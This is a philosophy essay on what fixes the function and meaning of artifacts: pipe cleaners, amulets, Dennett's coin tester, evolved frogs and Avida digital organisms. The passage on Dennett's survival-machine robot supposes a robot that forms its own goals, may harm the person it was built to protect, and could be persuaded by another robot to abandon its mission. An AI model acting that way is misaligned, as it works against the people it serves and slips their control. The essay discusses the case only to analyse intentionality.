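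Without such a limit, intentions would create functions too easily. De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, imagines a mad designer who sets out to build a spacecraft from matchsticks. The designer's intention does not make the result a spacecraft. Koslicki similarly observes that nobody can turn a pen into a thermometer by hanging it near a window and declaring it one.

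Uses that the maker never foresaw are a more serious problem for the view that the maker's intention determines an artifact's function. Eaton (2020) points out in *Artifacts and Their Functions* that the socket that once heated a car's cigarette lighter now mainly powers portable gadgets. Koslicki asks us to suppose that Alexander Graham Bell intended his telephone only as an aid for the hard of hearing. On that view, every telephone based on his design would be a hearing aid, whatever its users thought.

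One reply describes Bell's intention more generally, as making something that turns sound into electrical signals, but this misdescribes an inventor who had a particular use in mind. Simon Evnine's better reply is that people who deliberately establish a new use for an object can author a new kind of artifact. Callers would then have created a second kind of telephone, and the teachers in the pipe-cleaner story would have created the craft stem without manufacturing anything. Counting some users as authors saves the principle that authors decide what a thing is for, but it is then unclear why the object's maker should have any special say.

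Eaton also objects more generally that it would take something like magic for a maker's goals to enter an inanimate object. But nothing has to enter the object. A book can be a wedding present because the giver intended it as one. Eaton also notes that many products began as accidents. Teflon, for example, came from a failed attempt to produce a new refrigerant. This shows that a thing's function need not match the plan that produced it, though someone who thinks intentions determine function can answer that somebody noticed what Teflon could do and then intended to use it that way.

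### A plan that people pass on

The Dutch philosophers Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas start from what people do with objects. Their central notion is the use plan, a series of considered actions, including handling some object, that someone takes to reach a goal. The plan for a pipe cleaner might be to let the pipe cool, push the cleaner down the stem, twist it and pull it out. On their view, designing is mainly a matter of working out such a plan and communicating it, and it need not include describing a new object. The father who shows his neighbour how to make a dog is therefore a designer in their sense.

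Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, use this notion to explain when someone may ascribe a function to a thing. A person justifiably ascribes to an item the capacity to do F as its function, relative to a use plan and to an account (the evidence or explanation that the person relies on), if and only if the person meets three conditions:

- **I (intention).** The person believes that the item has the capacity to do F, and that the plan leads to its goals partly because of that capacity.
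- **C (causal role).** The person can justify these beliefs on the basis of the account.
- **E (evolution).** The person has communicated the plan to others and testified to these beliefs, or has received the plan along with testimony that the designer holds them.

The theory is called the ICE theory, after these initials. "Evolution" here means only that people pass the plan on. The justification need not be technical, since De Ridder allows that an inexperienced user can rely on what someone has told her or on the writing on the package.

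These conditions separate a function from the other things an object does. A car makes noise and pollutes the air, but the plan for using it succeeds because it can carry people. The conditions also fit the pipe cleaner's change of use well. It gains its craft function when the father passes his plan to somebody else, since he has good reason to think the wire will hold its shape. Houkes and Vermaas call a use proper or standard when society has institutionalised its plan, typically because recognised designers produced it, so the craft use would become standard around the time of the magazine article. The old function need not disappear. Houkes and Vermaas point out that people take aspirin in occasional high doses to relieve pain and in low daily doses to prevent blood clots, and the same tablet can serve either plan.

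The theory needs some repair to handle defective artifacts. In de Ridder's example, a practical joker has removed the microphone from a telephone. Until the owner finds out, she justifiably believes that the telephone can carry her voice, so she can ascribe the usual function to it. Once she finds out, she no longer believes this, and under condition I the telephone seems to lose its function just when she wants to call it broken. De Ridder therefore amends the condition to require only that she believe the telephone has the capacity or *should* have it. This gives the right answer, but the theory then relies on a prior fact about what the telephone should do. De Ridder bases that fact on the joker's interference and on what the designers communicated, so in this case the function again depends partly on the designers.

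On this theory, a prototype has a function only if its inventor tells someone about it. Miller (2005), in *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality*, imagines Robinson Crusoe inventing a tool for breaking open coconuts that nobody else ever uses or hears of. Crusoe has a plan and excellent evidence that it works, but he has told nobody about the plan, so he fails condition E. It would be strange to conclude that he is unjustified in saying what the tool is for.

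Whether the amulet meets the ICE conditions depends on who is ascribing the function. A villager who has learned about amulets from elders she has good reason to trust may satisfy all three conditions, while a visiting sceptic who handles the same amulet does not. This isn't a contradiction because, as Artiga points out, the theory is primarily about when people are justified in ascribing functions, rather than which functions things have. Two people with different evidence can both be justified in saying opposite things. But the question about the pipe cleaner was what makes it true that the object is for one thing or another. If the ICE conditions are the whole answer, its function is relative to plans and to people's beliefs about them, which is very close to what Searle meant by observer-relative.

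### Copies that exist because earlier ones worked

An object's function can differ from what people regularly do with it. Eaton gives the example of the paper clip. One survey found that people lose three out of ten paper clips and use only one in ten to hold papers together, yet that is what they are for. A fire extinguisher that hangs unused on a kitchen wall for twenty years is still for putting out fires.

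Eaton's alternative is to apply the selected-effects theory to artifacts, as Ruth Millikan and the philosopher Beth Preston had already done. MacIntyre (2015), in *Material Culture and Technological Determinism*, sets out the definition of a "direct proper function" that Millikan gave in 1984. Leaving out some refinements, a thing that belongs to a line of copies has F as its direct proper function if

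1. some of its ancestors did F,
2. they did F because of a certain feature, so that things with the feature did F more often than things without it, and
3. this connection between the feature and F helps to explain why the thing exists.

A white cotton pipe cleaner passes this test easily. Earlier cotton pipe cleaners soaked up tar because of their tufts, which bare wire lacks, so smokers bought more of them and the factory kept making them. The pipe cleaner on the tobacconist's shelf is there partly because of that history, even if it is defective or nobody ever buys it.

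On this account, an object's function can change while the object stays the same. Breeders gave the basset hound long ears, Eaton explains, because they help trap scent when the dog is tracking small game. Few people in the United States now hunt with bassets, but breeders still select for long ears because buyers find them endearing. Eaton concludes that the ears have acquired a new proper function without changing shape. Thomas Edison thought of the phonograph mainly as a machine for dictation, talking books and similar uses, with music almost an afterthought. But manufacturers kept the modifications that made it better at playing music, so playing music became its function.

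In the same way, pipe cleaners acquire the function of craft material when their success in classrooms begins to explain why factories make more of them. This happens later than it does on the use-plan theory. The father's dog and the magazine article help cause the sales that change the function, but they do not change it themselves. By the time the purple ones appear, their ancestors have a record of holding the shapes that children bend them into, so the purple ones are for crafts from the start. The factory may still make white ones for smokers. Pipe cleaners therefore have no single function now, because they belong to two lines of copying with a common origin.

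The copying theory has a weakness, which Preston accepts: it leaves the first member of any line without a proper function. If a prototype works, she says, it has a function in Robert Cummins's causal-role sense, because it contributes to some larger activity, and it acquires a proper function only after people have copied it for its success. If it doesn't work, she says, it has no function of any kind, and we should "disregard our intuitions" to the contrary. Koslicki objects that the prototype would then also lack any basis for belonging to one kind of artifact or another, so nothing would make a failed can opener a can opener. Preston's answer is also hard to reconcile with what inventors do, since an inventor who takes a failed prototype back to the workbench is trying to make it do what it is for.

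According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan introduced derived proper functions partly to deal with this problem. If a device has the function of making things for some purpose, those things inherit that purpose, so a chameleon's new shade of brown is for camouflage even if no chameleon has been that shade before. Millikan thinks that human intentions are devices of this sort. We evolved the capacity to form intentions because acting on them tended to bring about what we intended, so an intention has the function of bringing about its own fulfilment. When an inventor makes something intending it to open cans, opening cans is its derived function, even if it works on a new principle or fails to open them.

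An ordinary can opener therefore has the same function twice, once from the can openers it descends from and once from the intention behind it. Artiga thinks this multiplies functions needlessly, but having both sources is useful when they give different functions. When the factory makes its extra batch of white pipe cleaners for schools, it copies a design that has survived because it cleaned pipes, but it intends the batch for crafts. On Millikan's account, those pipe cleaners have a direct function of cleaning pipes and a derived function of being craft material. Later batches, which the factory makes because the first one sold well to schools, also have being craft material as a direct function.

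The amulet is the hardest case for the copying theory. Amulets have never warded off evil spirits, so that can't be why people copy them. Preston calls such supposed functions "phantom functions". The theory might still give amulets a different function. If they make their wearers less anxious, and people make more of them for that reason, then their function is reassurance, even though no wearer would describe it that way. An amulet can also have the derived function of warding off evil if its maker intends it to, but this makes function depend on intentions again, which Preston and Eaton wanted to avoid.

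| | Maker's intention | Use plan | Copying for an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prototype** | Has the function its maker intends | Someone can ascribe a function once the designer passes on a justified plan | Has no direct function, but Millikan allows a derived one |
| **Defective specimen** | Keeps its function, unless it falls too far short of the intention | Keeps it, if people justifiably believe that it works or should work | Keeps it |
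| **New use that becomes standard** | Counts when makers adopt the purpose; for Neander, as soon as a user does | Counts when people pass on a justified plan | Counts when success in the new use explains further copies |
| **Amulet** | Is for warding off evil | Depends on whether the believer is justified | Is not directly for warding off evil, but may be for something else |

### How much the physical object decides

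None of these theories gives much weight to the obvious fact that a pipe cleaner made of glass could do neither of its jobs. Kroes thinks Searle's account of artifacts is inconsistent about how much such facts matter. Searle contrasts screwdrivers with money. People can make almost anything serve as money by collectively accepting it as such, but no amount of acceptance will enable a wet noodle to drive a screw. A screwdriver works because of its physical structure, and one person can use an object as a chair regardless of what anyone else thinks.

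Kroes then compares the statement that an object has the function of driving screws with the statement that it has a physical structure such that, under certain conditions, it will drive screws. Searle seems to think that an object with the right structure is undoubtedly a screwdriver. If so, and if we ignore screwdrivers that don't work, each statement implies the other. Assigning the function would then be just another way of describing the structure, and nobody's attitude would have added anything to the object.

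Kroes goes on to argue that the two statements are not equivalent. A snapped screwdriver can still have the function of driving screws even though it has lost the structure for it, and a coin can have that structure without being for driving screws. He concludes that technical artifacts have a dual nature, partly physical and partly a matter of intention, and that it is difficult to say how the two fit together.

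An object's physical structure limits what it can do, but it is less clear that structure limits what the object can be *for*. Houkes and Vermaas build a limit into their theory by requiring a justified belief in the object's capacities. Artiga rejects this requirement, citing Oscillococcinum, a homeopathic remedy made by diluting duck liver and heart to one part in 10^400. Artiga argues that when scientists say the remedy cannot treat disease, they assume that treating disease is its function and object that it fails.

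This seems right about the remedy but not about the matchstick spacecraft, perhaps because thousands of people make, sell and take the remedy as medicine, while only one deluded man regards the matchsticks as a spacecraft. If so, physical structure restricts an artifact's function mainly by limiting what people will believe it can do.

### False or trivial?

Miller thinks Searle's claim that artifacts are observer-relative is "either false or trivial". In its ordinary sense, he says, "observer-relative" describes things that depend on how matters seem to someone, such as a visual experience. If the claim is that artifacts are like this, it is false. Miller imagines a community of hippies on drugs who see an ice cream cone as a screwdriver. The cone does not become a screwdriver, because no one designed it to drive screws and it can't drive them. If the claim is only that makers and users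 have intentions, and that intentions are states of a subject, it is true but trivial.

The ice cream cone is a weak objection to Searle, who never held that thinking something is a screwdriver is enough to make it one. But Kroes quotes a stronger remark by Searle, that in these cases "part of satisfying a description is being thought to satisfy that description". A case from Miller bears on this remark. Crusoe, who has become a hopeless pessimist, believes that his new coconut opener cannot work. Man Friday finds it and opens coconuts with it, but drugs that Crusoe has given him make him believe he never succeeds. The object is an artifact that Crusoe designed and Friday uses, although neither of them believes that it is one.

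If Miller is right about this case, nobody has to think that an artifact satisfies its description. But most of Searle's account still holds, because he usually says that people must use, make *or* regard a thing as a screwdriver, and Crusoe and Friday meet two of these conditions between them. Miller's example therefore shows that people's intentions and actions matter, not their beliefs about the result.

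It is harder to accept that the remaining claim is trivial. Sociologists sometimes identify functions that nobody intended. Artiga's example is a totem pole, which may strengthen a group's sense of identity although nobody in the group put it up for that reason. If groups keep making totem poles because the poles have this effect, then on the copying theory strengthening identity is one of their functions. Anyone who says that a function always depends on somebody's intention to produce it must deny this. So Preston and Eaton reject the claim that Miller calls trivial.

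### Combining intention and copying

The failures of each theory tend to be successes for another. Intentions explain prototypes and amulets but not totem poles, and copying does the reverse. Preston responds by recognising two kinds of function, one from Millikan and one from Cummins. Artiga would rather have a single notion, and his Dual-Aspect Theory combines two conditions. An effect F is a *paradigm* case of an artifact's function if and only if

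1. people have reproduced things of that type partly because those things did F, and
2. someone with control over the object designs it, produces it or intends to use it to do F.

An effect that satisfies only one of the conditions is still a function, but a marginal one, as a penguin is an atypical bird. A hammer's function satisfies both conditions, an amulet's only the one about intentions, and a totem pole's only the one about reproduction. The theory also allows for Post-it notes, whose adhesive came from a chemist who was trying to make a very strong glue. Their function depends mainly on what users intend and why manufacturers keep making them.

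Artiga requires control over an object so that idle thoughts cannot give it a function. Nobody can give the Eiffel Tower the function of being a huge bird's nest just by deciding so in his living room. But the requirement is weak, since Artiga thinks that moving an object, or deliberately leaving it alone, can be enough. The philosopher Sune Holm raised a case against intention theories in which someone intends to use a pipe cleaner as a coffee machine. On Artiga's theory, the pipe cleaner does seem to acquire the marginal function of making coffee, though it does not become a coffee machine, because the kind of thing it is does not depend on function alone. Artiga replies that people seldom have such unreasonable intentions. That is true, but it only explains why such functions are rare and gives no reason to accept them when they occur.

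The theory describes the pipe cleaner's history well. The father's dog gives one pipe cleaner a marginal function, and the craft function becomes central as factories begin to make pipe cleaners because of their success in schools. The change is gradual, so Artiga does not have to choose a date. However, treating the two conditions as aspects of one property is a disadvantage for the question of observer-relativity. Without what its maker had in mind, nothing makes an amulet an object for warding off evil. Totem poles would still be for strengthening the group without what their makers had in mind, as long as the reasons why people kept making them remained. The word "function" may well cover both cases, but only the amulet's function consists in somebody's attitude.

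### Pipe cleaners after everyone has forgotten pipes

Suppose people give up smoking and eventually forget that anyone ever smoked. Someone then opens an old carton of pipe cleaners that a factory made for a tobacconist. Everyone who sees them thinks they are for making toy animals.

On the use-plan theory, the finders are probably right. Houkes and Vermaas allow an object's kind to change as people adopt and abandon plans, and nobody now has a plan that involves a pipe. On the maker's-intention theory, everybody is wrong, because the makers intended the pipe cleaners in the carton for smokers. Everybody is also wrong on the copying theory, since those pipe cleaners exist because earlier ones succeeded at cleaning pipes. This would be true even if nobody discovered it, but an archaeologist might do so from old order books and tar stains, much as biologists discovered the function of the heart.

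So past intentions and past copying can each give an object a function that no living person recognises. This does not make the function intrinsic, because it might still depend on the attitudes of people who are now dead. On the maker's-intention theory it does, because an object's function is what its maker meant it to do.

The copying theory is less straightforward. Every step in the pipe cleaner's history involves someone who wanted something. Smokers wanted clean pipes, shopkeepers wanted customers, and manufacturers wanted orders. Eaton says that an artifact succeeds, in the sense that matters for selection, when some members of society value what it does. Hearts, by contrast, spread because they kept animals alive, whether or not anyone valued the result. Searle could therefore say that the copying theory still makes an artifact's function depend on people's attitudes, only those of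 more people over a longer time.

Defenders of the theory have two good replies. One is that the copying can go on without anyone intending its overall result. MacIntyre's example is a footpath, which lasts because people walk along it to get to the other end, although almost none of them are trying to maintain it. The other reply is that purposes depend on objects as much as the reverse. Preston remarks that people can intend to put a plate under a flowerpot only in a culture with both plates and potted plants. Likewise, a child wants a packet of pipe cleaners because she has seen what other children make from them. Crawford Elder goes further and holds that the history of copying shapes the work of the artisan's hands, largely independently of the artisan's will.

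These replies show that no individual's purpose fixes the function, but not that the function could have arisen without purposes. In this respect a pipe cleaner is like a sheepdog, whose eagerness to herd came from breeders' wishes but doesn't consist in them. On the copying theory, the old white pipe cleaners are for cleaning pipes because earlier ones cleaned pipes and this led to more of them. Smokers' wishes explain why cleaning pipes led to more pipe cleaners, but the function would have been the same if a mindless process had produced that result. Unlike the sheepdog, which has an interest in herding, a pipe cleaner has no interest in pipes. If the forgotten ones turn out to be too thick for any pipe stem, they fall short of a standard set by their history, but they are no worse off.

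## The coin tester: do its states mean anything apart from how people use it?

A coin tester, the part of a vending machine that accepts some coins and rejects others, seems to be right or wrong about things, whereas a pipe cleaner never is, even when it acquires a new purpose. When the tester accepts a worthless metal disc, we naturally say that it has mistaken the disc for a coin. A blunt knife also fails at its job, but it hasn't mistaken one thing for another. The coin tester therefore raises the question of whether anything inside it is about coins, which concerns intentionality as well as function.

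The American philosopher Daniel Dennett used the coin tester in *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987) to begin an argument that ends with human minds. He retold the example at greater length in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). He explained in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993) that he chose the coin tester because it is even less like a mind than a thermostat is. He wanted an uncontroversial example so that he could challenge people to say what changes in more complicated cases.

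### The same coin in Panama

Dennett calls his tester a "two-bitser", after the slang for a quarter. An American factory builds it to accept US quarters. When someone inserts a quarter, the tester goes into an internal state, Q, which loosely means "this is a genuine quarter". It sometimes goes into Q when someone inserts a fake coin, or slug, and it sometimes rejects a genuine quarter.

Nothing in the tester's mechanism shows which of its responses are mistakes. Suppose discs of some kind, K, have the physical properties that the tester responds to, so they put it into state Q by the same laws of physics as quarters do. We could say that the tester detects quarters and wrongly accepts K discs, or that it detects anything that is either a quarter or a K disc, in which case accepting a K disc is not a mistake. Dennett thinks that only the shared intentions of the people who design, build,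 own and use the tester make it a detector of quarters.

Now suppose someone installs the tester in a soft-drink machine in Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, so standard vending machines could not distinguish them. The mechanism is unchanged, and the tester responds to the same objects as before. But accepting a quarter-balboa, which was a mistake in the United States, is now correct, and accepting a US quarter is now a mistake.

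Dennett adds a counter to make it harder to say when the change happens. The tester has recorded 1,435,792 acceptances in ten years of American service, and its first quarter-balboa adds one more. That acceptance might be correct, or the tester might still be mistaking a quarter-balboa for a quarter. Dennett's answer depends on why the tester is in Panama. If the new owners chose it because it accepts quarter-balboas, its first acceptance is correct, even if they forget to reset the counter. If it got there by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, though people may gradually come to rely on it without deciding to.

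Dennett thinks this gradual change is a problem for Searle because he takes Searle to believe that an artifact gets its functions from its makers' mental acts. But Searle thinks its functions can come from its users too, and people who have fallen into the habit of relying on a tester are using it.

### Fodor's retort

The example came from a group discussion of a draft of *Psychosemantics*, a book by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. The topic was how a state can misrepresent something, and Dennett suggested starting with a vending machine that accepts a slug. Fodor immediately replied that the case was irrelevant, because Searle was "right about artifacts like that". Fodor thought such artifacts have only derived intentionality, as ink on paper does.

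Fodor seems to be right about the coin tester. If it were still running in an abandoned arcade, where coins and washers occasionally rolled off a collapsing shelf into the slot, it would accept some and reject others. But if we leave out what people wanted from it, no acceptance would be a mistake. Unlike a thermostat, which at least tends to restore a certain temperature, the tester doesn't steer towards anything.

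A selected-effects theorist could look for a standard in the tester's past, since factories went on making such testers because earlier ones accepted quarters. Dennett agrees with Millikan that what matters in Panama is whether somebody selected the tester for detecting quarter-balboas. But this history does not settle exactly what Q is about. The quarters that earlier testers accepted were also objects worth twenty-five cents and discs of a certain weight and width. We say Q is about quarters because we know what the owners wanted.

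### Frogs and marsh gas

Dennett next applies the same reasoning to a frog. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and three colleagues reported that a frog's visual system is sensitive to small, dark, moving spots, which in nature are nearly always flies. The frog shoots out its tongue in response. Fodor objected that an evolutionary account cannot determine whether the frog's state means "fly" or "fly or small dark projectile".

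Dennett replies that we can settle this, as far as it can be settled, by asking what selection favoured. He imagines zookeepers who rescue a dying species of frog and feed the frogs by launching pellets past them. After some generations, none of the frogs has seen a fly, and those better at spotting pellets have left more offspring. By then the state in the frog's eye is about pellets, though the change has no exact date. Dennett doesn't regard this vagueness as a defect, because if the frogs' eyes had responded only to flies, selection could never have produced frogs that live on pellets.

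Dennett's human example is a tribe with a word, "glug", for an invisible, explosive gas they sometimes find in their marshes. All the gas they have found is methane. A visitor shows them acetylene, another gaseous hydrocarbon, and they call it glug. They are mistaken if "glug" means methane, but right if it means any gaseous hydrocarbon. Dennett argues that nothing in their past behaviour or present dispositions favours either reading, and that there is no deeper fact about what they mean.

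This is good evidence that human meanings are sometimes indeterminate, but weaker evidence that they depend on other people's purposes as the coin tester's do. After a chemistry lesson, the tribe could decide to use "glug" only for methane, and their decision would settle what they meant from then on. The tester's owners, not the tester, settle whether Q is about quarters or quarter-balboas.

### The boxes and the sleeper

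Dennett also tries to show that meaning can help to explain what an artifact does. He imagines two sealed boxes joined by a wire. One button on box A always turns on a red light on box B, and another always turns on a green light. Scientists examine the signals and can't find what all the "red" ones have in common. One button makes box A send a true sentence and the other makes it send a false one, and box B checks each sentence against its own store of facts. An American programmed box A, and a Swede programmed box B in Swedish, so the boxes have very little in common except that they describe the same world. On Mars they would behave in the same way, but Martian scientists would not understand why until they guessed that the signals were about something.

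Many philosophers would object that the signals get their meaning from Al and Bo. Dennett answers with a thought experiment in which someone wants to see the year 2401 and can survive until then only by hibernating in a refrigerated capsule. A fixed installation could not move if somebody decided to build a road through it, so engineers put the capsule inside a giant robot that can look for energy and avoid danger.

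Other sleepers have robots too, which compete for energy and may form alliances or turn out to be parasites. Since the engineers cannot foresee four centuries of events, they design the robot to work out its own intermediate goals. Some of these goals may occupy it for a hundred years, and some may harm the sleeper. Another robot might persuade it to give up its original mission.

Dennett calls the view that an artifact's intentionality always comes from its makers or users "client centrism". On this view, the robot's states are about floods and rivals only because of a person who has been unconscious for centuries. Dennett argues that anyone who accepts this must say the same about people, and he relies on Richard Dawkins's description of living bodies as survival machines for their genes. If the robot's meanings belong to the sleeper because engineers built it to preserve the sleeper, then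 our meanings belong to our genes, which Dennett calls the "Unmeant Meaners".

Dennett instead recommends accepting that a sufficiently complicated robot has intentionality as real as ours, whatever its makers wanted from it. Fred Dretske suggested to him that an artifact could acquire original intentionality but could not be created with it. He partly agrees, as long as nobody expects to find an exact moment when it begins.

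### Do genes have meanings to lend?

Al has beliefs, so he can give the signals from box A a meaning. It is much less clear how genes could give our own states meaning. Dennett wrote in *Postscript, 1994* that the biology behind his argument is uncontested, and that the process that designed our bodies tracks the "interests" (his quotation marks) of genes. A biologist can accept this whole account without thinking that a gene wants or means anything.

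Fred Adams, a philosopher at the University of Delaware, thinks that Dennett confuses two kinds of derivation. He explains the difference in a comment on the blog post *The Original/Derived Distinction in Criticisms of EMH* (2009). A thought is causally derived if some process produced it, as some process must have produced the first thought on earth. It is semantically derived if another mind imposed its meaning. Another comment on the post quotes John Haugeland's more exact definition, on which intentionality is derived only if it comes from something else with the same content, as a photocopy gets its picture from the original page.

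This definition helps with all of Dennett's examples. The coin tester's state is about quarter-balboas because its owners have quarter-balboas in mind, so its meaning is derived. A commuter's belief that the bus leaves at nine is not derived in Haugeland's sense, because her genes helped to build the brain that has the belief but, since no gene represents a bus, did not supply its content. The robot falls in between. The sleeper supplied its aim of reaching 2401, but if the robot learns to avoid a particular rival in one valley, it has a state that seems to be about something the sleeper and the engineers never thought of.

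Dennett replies that selection and human designers differ only in degree. In 1993 he conceded that selection "can only filter" whatever variations happen to arise, but added that some engineers are doltish too, and adopt a good design only if it happens to occur to them. He thinks that no system, human or otherwise, tracks reasons perfectly. But even a dull engineer, unlike selection, has foresight and can have in mind the thing that a machine's state will be about.

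Bence Nanay sets this difference aside in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines* (2006). He grants Dennett that our intentionality is derived if natural selection explains it in the same way as a programmer's design explains a computer's, but he doubts that it does. One reason is the philosopher Elliott Sober's argument, much like Cummins's point about the contractile vacuole, that selection removes creatures without giving the survivors their traits. Nanay does not claim that Sober is right, only that Dennett's position requires him to be wrong.

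Nanay also argues that Dennett cannot derive function from selection without circularity. A corkscrew is for opening bottles because somebody designed that model to open them. To say that a heart is for pumping because selection favoured pumping, we first need to know that it is the same type of thing as the ancestral hearts that selection favoured. Biologists often define hearts by their function, but function is what Dennett has to explain. We cannot classify hearts by shape, because a malformed heart is still a heart. Common descent is not enough either, because an eagle's wing and an ancient amphibian's foreleg belong to the same line of descent. Nanay thinks we can rule out the foreleg as too remote an ancestor only if we already know what selection favoured at each stage.

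But we can ask about a limb's past before deciding whether it is a wing. We can trace the eagle's forelimb back through the line of copies and ask which effect most recently explains why limbs in that line survived. The answer is flying, and "wing" can then name a limb with that history. How recent the selection must be is vague, as it is for penguins, but the account is not circular. Nanay's contrast also assumes that a designer's work settles what a machine is for, and the tester in Panama is a counterexample. Selection can therefore explain the functions of minds reasonably well, but Dennett's difficulty is that explaining a function is not the same as supplying a meaning.

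### What Dennett denies

Adams and Kenneth Aizawa hold in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* that thinking always involves content that is not derived, so if Dennett were right, nobody would ever have thought anything. They distinguish four claims in his essay "The Myth of Original Intentionality" and argue that he does not establish any of them for the contents of thoughts. The first two are that humans lack original intentionality and that they have only the derived kind. He also seems to claim that there is no distinction between the two kinds, and that nothing has original intentionality.

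Dennett's claims do not fit together well. If there is no distinction between original and derived intentionality, it makes no sense to say that all of ours is derived. And if ours is derived from natural selection, the derivation has to end somewhere. In a passage that Nanay quotes, Dennett says that the intentionality of natural selection is "just as real" as ours. Selection did not derive it from anything, so original intentionality would exist after all. If selection's intentionality is only a manner of speaking, then we have not derived anything from it.

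One can avoid these problems by reading the survival-machine argument as a conditional addressed to Dennett's opponents: if the robot's meanings are borrowed because of how it came about, so are theirs. On this reading, Dennett himself claims only that when every interpretation leaves open what a thought means, no deeper fact inside anyone's head settles it, and he offers the tribe's word as evidence. That claim would be a large one even if nobody's meanings were borrowed.

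So a Dennettian could accept original intentionality. David Beisecker has argued that the notion, once clarified, is much less of a myth than Dennett claims. One way to clarify it is to separate two requirements. The stronger one is that a state have a perfectly definite meaning that no interpretation could change, and Dennett denies that any state has one. The weaker one is only that a state have a meaning it did not get from somebody else's state with the same meaning. The tribe's use of "glug" meets the weaker requirement even though its meaning is vague.

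Adams and Aizawa also raise what they call the problem of the lone thinker, which the 2009 blog post mentions. If a state means something only because someone interprets it, a creature thinking alone in the universe would have no meaningful thoughts. Dennett can answer that his two boxes would go on sorting truths from falsehoods on an empty planet, and that an interpreter who arrived later would discover that pattern. But if the pattern was there before anyone interpreted it, it does not depend on an observer, and Dennett's view is closer to his opponents' than the word "myth" suggests.

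### How Searle could answer

Searle would presumably deny that our thoughts borrow their meaning from genes just because natural selection produced them. On his account, we speak only as if genes wanted things, as when we call a lawn thirsty, so genes have no meanings for anyone to borrow. Our thoughts can therefore be products of selection and still have original meaning.

This answers the argument about genes, but it also means that Searle cannot dismiss the robot just because engineers built it, and needs another reason to say that its states are not about anything. Dennett says his opponents admit that such a robot is possible and dispute only its "metaphysical status", which he considers too fine a point to insist on. Searle's reason is that following a program is not enough for understanding. His example is a man in a closed room who answers Chinese messages by looking up the symbols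 in a rule book, without understanding any of them.

Adams accepts the example but draws a different conclusion. The symbols mean something to Chinese speakers but nothing to the man, so Adams argues that a machine with a mind would need symbols that meant something to the machine itself because of its own dealings with its surroundings. The man deals only with symbols, whereas the robot has spent centuries finding fuel and escaping from rivals. Searle could reply that more sensors only bring in more symbols, which mean no more to the robot than Chinese does to the man, but by then neither side is arguing about who built the robot.

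### Whose goals are the robot's?

In *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts* (1990), Dennett applies the same reasoning to purposes. He regards an inventor as just another user, who may have an outdated opinion of what a device is for. A robot's designers may also be wrong about its internal states, because its design may have changed in response to its surroundings in ways they can no longer work out. Dennett calls "What is it for?" and "What does it mean?" twin questions, and argues that if no deeper fact answers one, none answers the other.

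The coin tester's owners settle its goal and the meaning of its states at once, but in other systems the goal can be much clearer than the meaning. Suppose the sleeper's robot heads for the nearest source of power and changes course when somebody moves the source. We can be confident that it is seeking power without knowing whether its internal state is about fuel, heat or electricity.

The argument about origins applies to goals more easily than the argument about meanings does. If the robot's goals belong to the sleeper only because engineers built it to serve the sleeper, then ours belong to our genes for the same reason, which hardly anyone would accept. A couple who decide not to have children are pursuing a goal of their own, although natural selection shaped their desires by favoring those that led to more descendants. As with the sheepdogs, coming into existence to serve an end does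 not by itself make a thing's goals somebody else's. A critic can still argue that the robot has no goals of its own because it isn't conscious or has no needs, but that objection isn't about origins, since it would apply equally to a robot that had formed by chance.

Suppose the refrigeration fails in 2200 and the sleeper dies, but the robot cannot detect this. It continues to find power and move away from floods, with no maker, user or observer left. It pursues these ends independently of anyone's attitude, just as a torpedo pursues a ship. But the robot is maintaining itself to protect a dead body, so unless its own survival is good for it apart from that job, nobody will benefit from its reaching 2401.

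## Digital organisms: functions that evolved inside a computer

Digital organisms are partly designed, like the coin tester, and partly shaped by selection, like the heart. They are short computer programs that copy themselves, with occasional errors, and compete for time on a processor. People write the first program, but after thousands of generations its descendants can contain machinery that nobody wrote. The selected-effects theory holds that a part's function is the past effect that explains why parts of its kind spread. If the theory is right, some of this machinery may have a function in the same sense that a heart does.

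### How a program can reproduce

The best-known system of this kind is Avida, which Charles Ofria, C. Titus Brown and Chris Adami began to develop in 1993. Ofria and Wilke describe each organism in *Avida* as a string of instructions, its genome, with its own simulated processor. The processor carries out the instructions in order and returns to the beginning when it reaches the end. Some instructions move or compare numbers, and one copies an instruction from one place in memory to another. If the instructions come in a suitable order, the organism builds a copy of its genome, and Avida places the copy in the population with its own processor.

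The copying is deliberately unreliable. In the experiment described below, each copied instruction had a 1 in 400 chance of changing into a different one, and each new genome had a 5 per cent chance of gaining an instruction and a 5 per cent chance of losing one. A program of 50 instructions therefore made a perfect copy about four times in five. The population had room for 3,600 organisms, and each newborn took its parent's place or a neighbour's, destroying any organism there. Programs that copied themselves faster left more descendants, and their speed depended partly on how much processor time Avida gave them.

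Adami's idea was to give extra processor time to organisms that performed useful calculations. The system would check only the numbers they output, leaving the method of producing them to evolution.

### Fifty populations

In 2003, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to trace, step by step, how programs that lacked a complex ability evolved it, in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*. Richard Lenski, a microbiologist, had been studying the evolution of bacteria in his laboratory since 1988, and the team also included Adami and the philosopher Robert Pennock.

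The ability was a logic operation called EQU, short for "equals". An organism receives two strings of 32 binary digits and has to output a 1 wherever they have the same digit and a 0 wherever they differ. With strings of only four digits, the correct answer for 1100 and 1010 is 1001. Avida's language has a single logical instruction, "nand", which gives 0 where both inputs have a 1 and gives 1 everywhere else. Building EQU from it takes at least five steps, for example:

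1. 1100 nand 1010 = 0111
2. 1100 nand 1100 = 0011
3. 1010 nand 1010 = 0101
4. 0011 nand 0101 = 1110
5. 0111 nand 1110 = 1001

An organism must also fetch the strings, store the intermediate results and output the answer. The shortest program the experimenters could write for EQU had 19 instructions, and it could not copy itself.

The hand-written ancestor had 50 instructions. Fifteen were enough for it to copy itself, and the other 35 did nothing. Each population began with 3,600 identical ancestors and ran for nearly 16,000 generations, counted at the ancestor's rate of reproduction. An organism that performed any of nine logic operations had its processor time multiplied, by 2 for the simplest operations and by 32 for EQU. It could earn each reward only once in its life.

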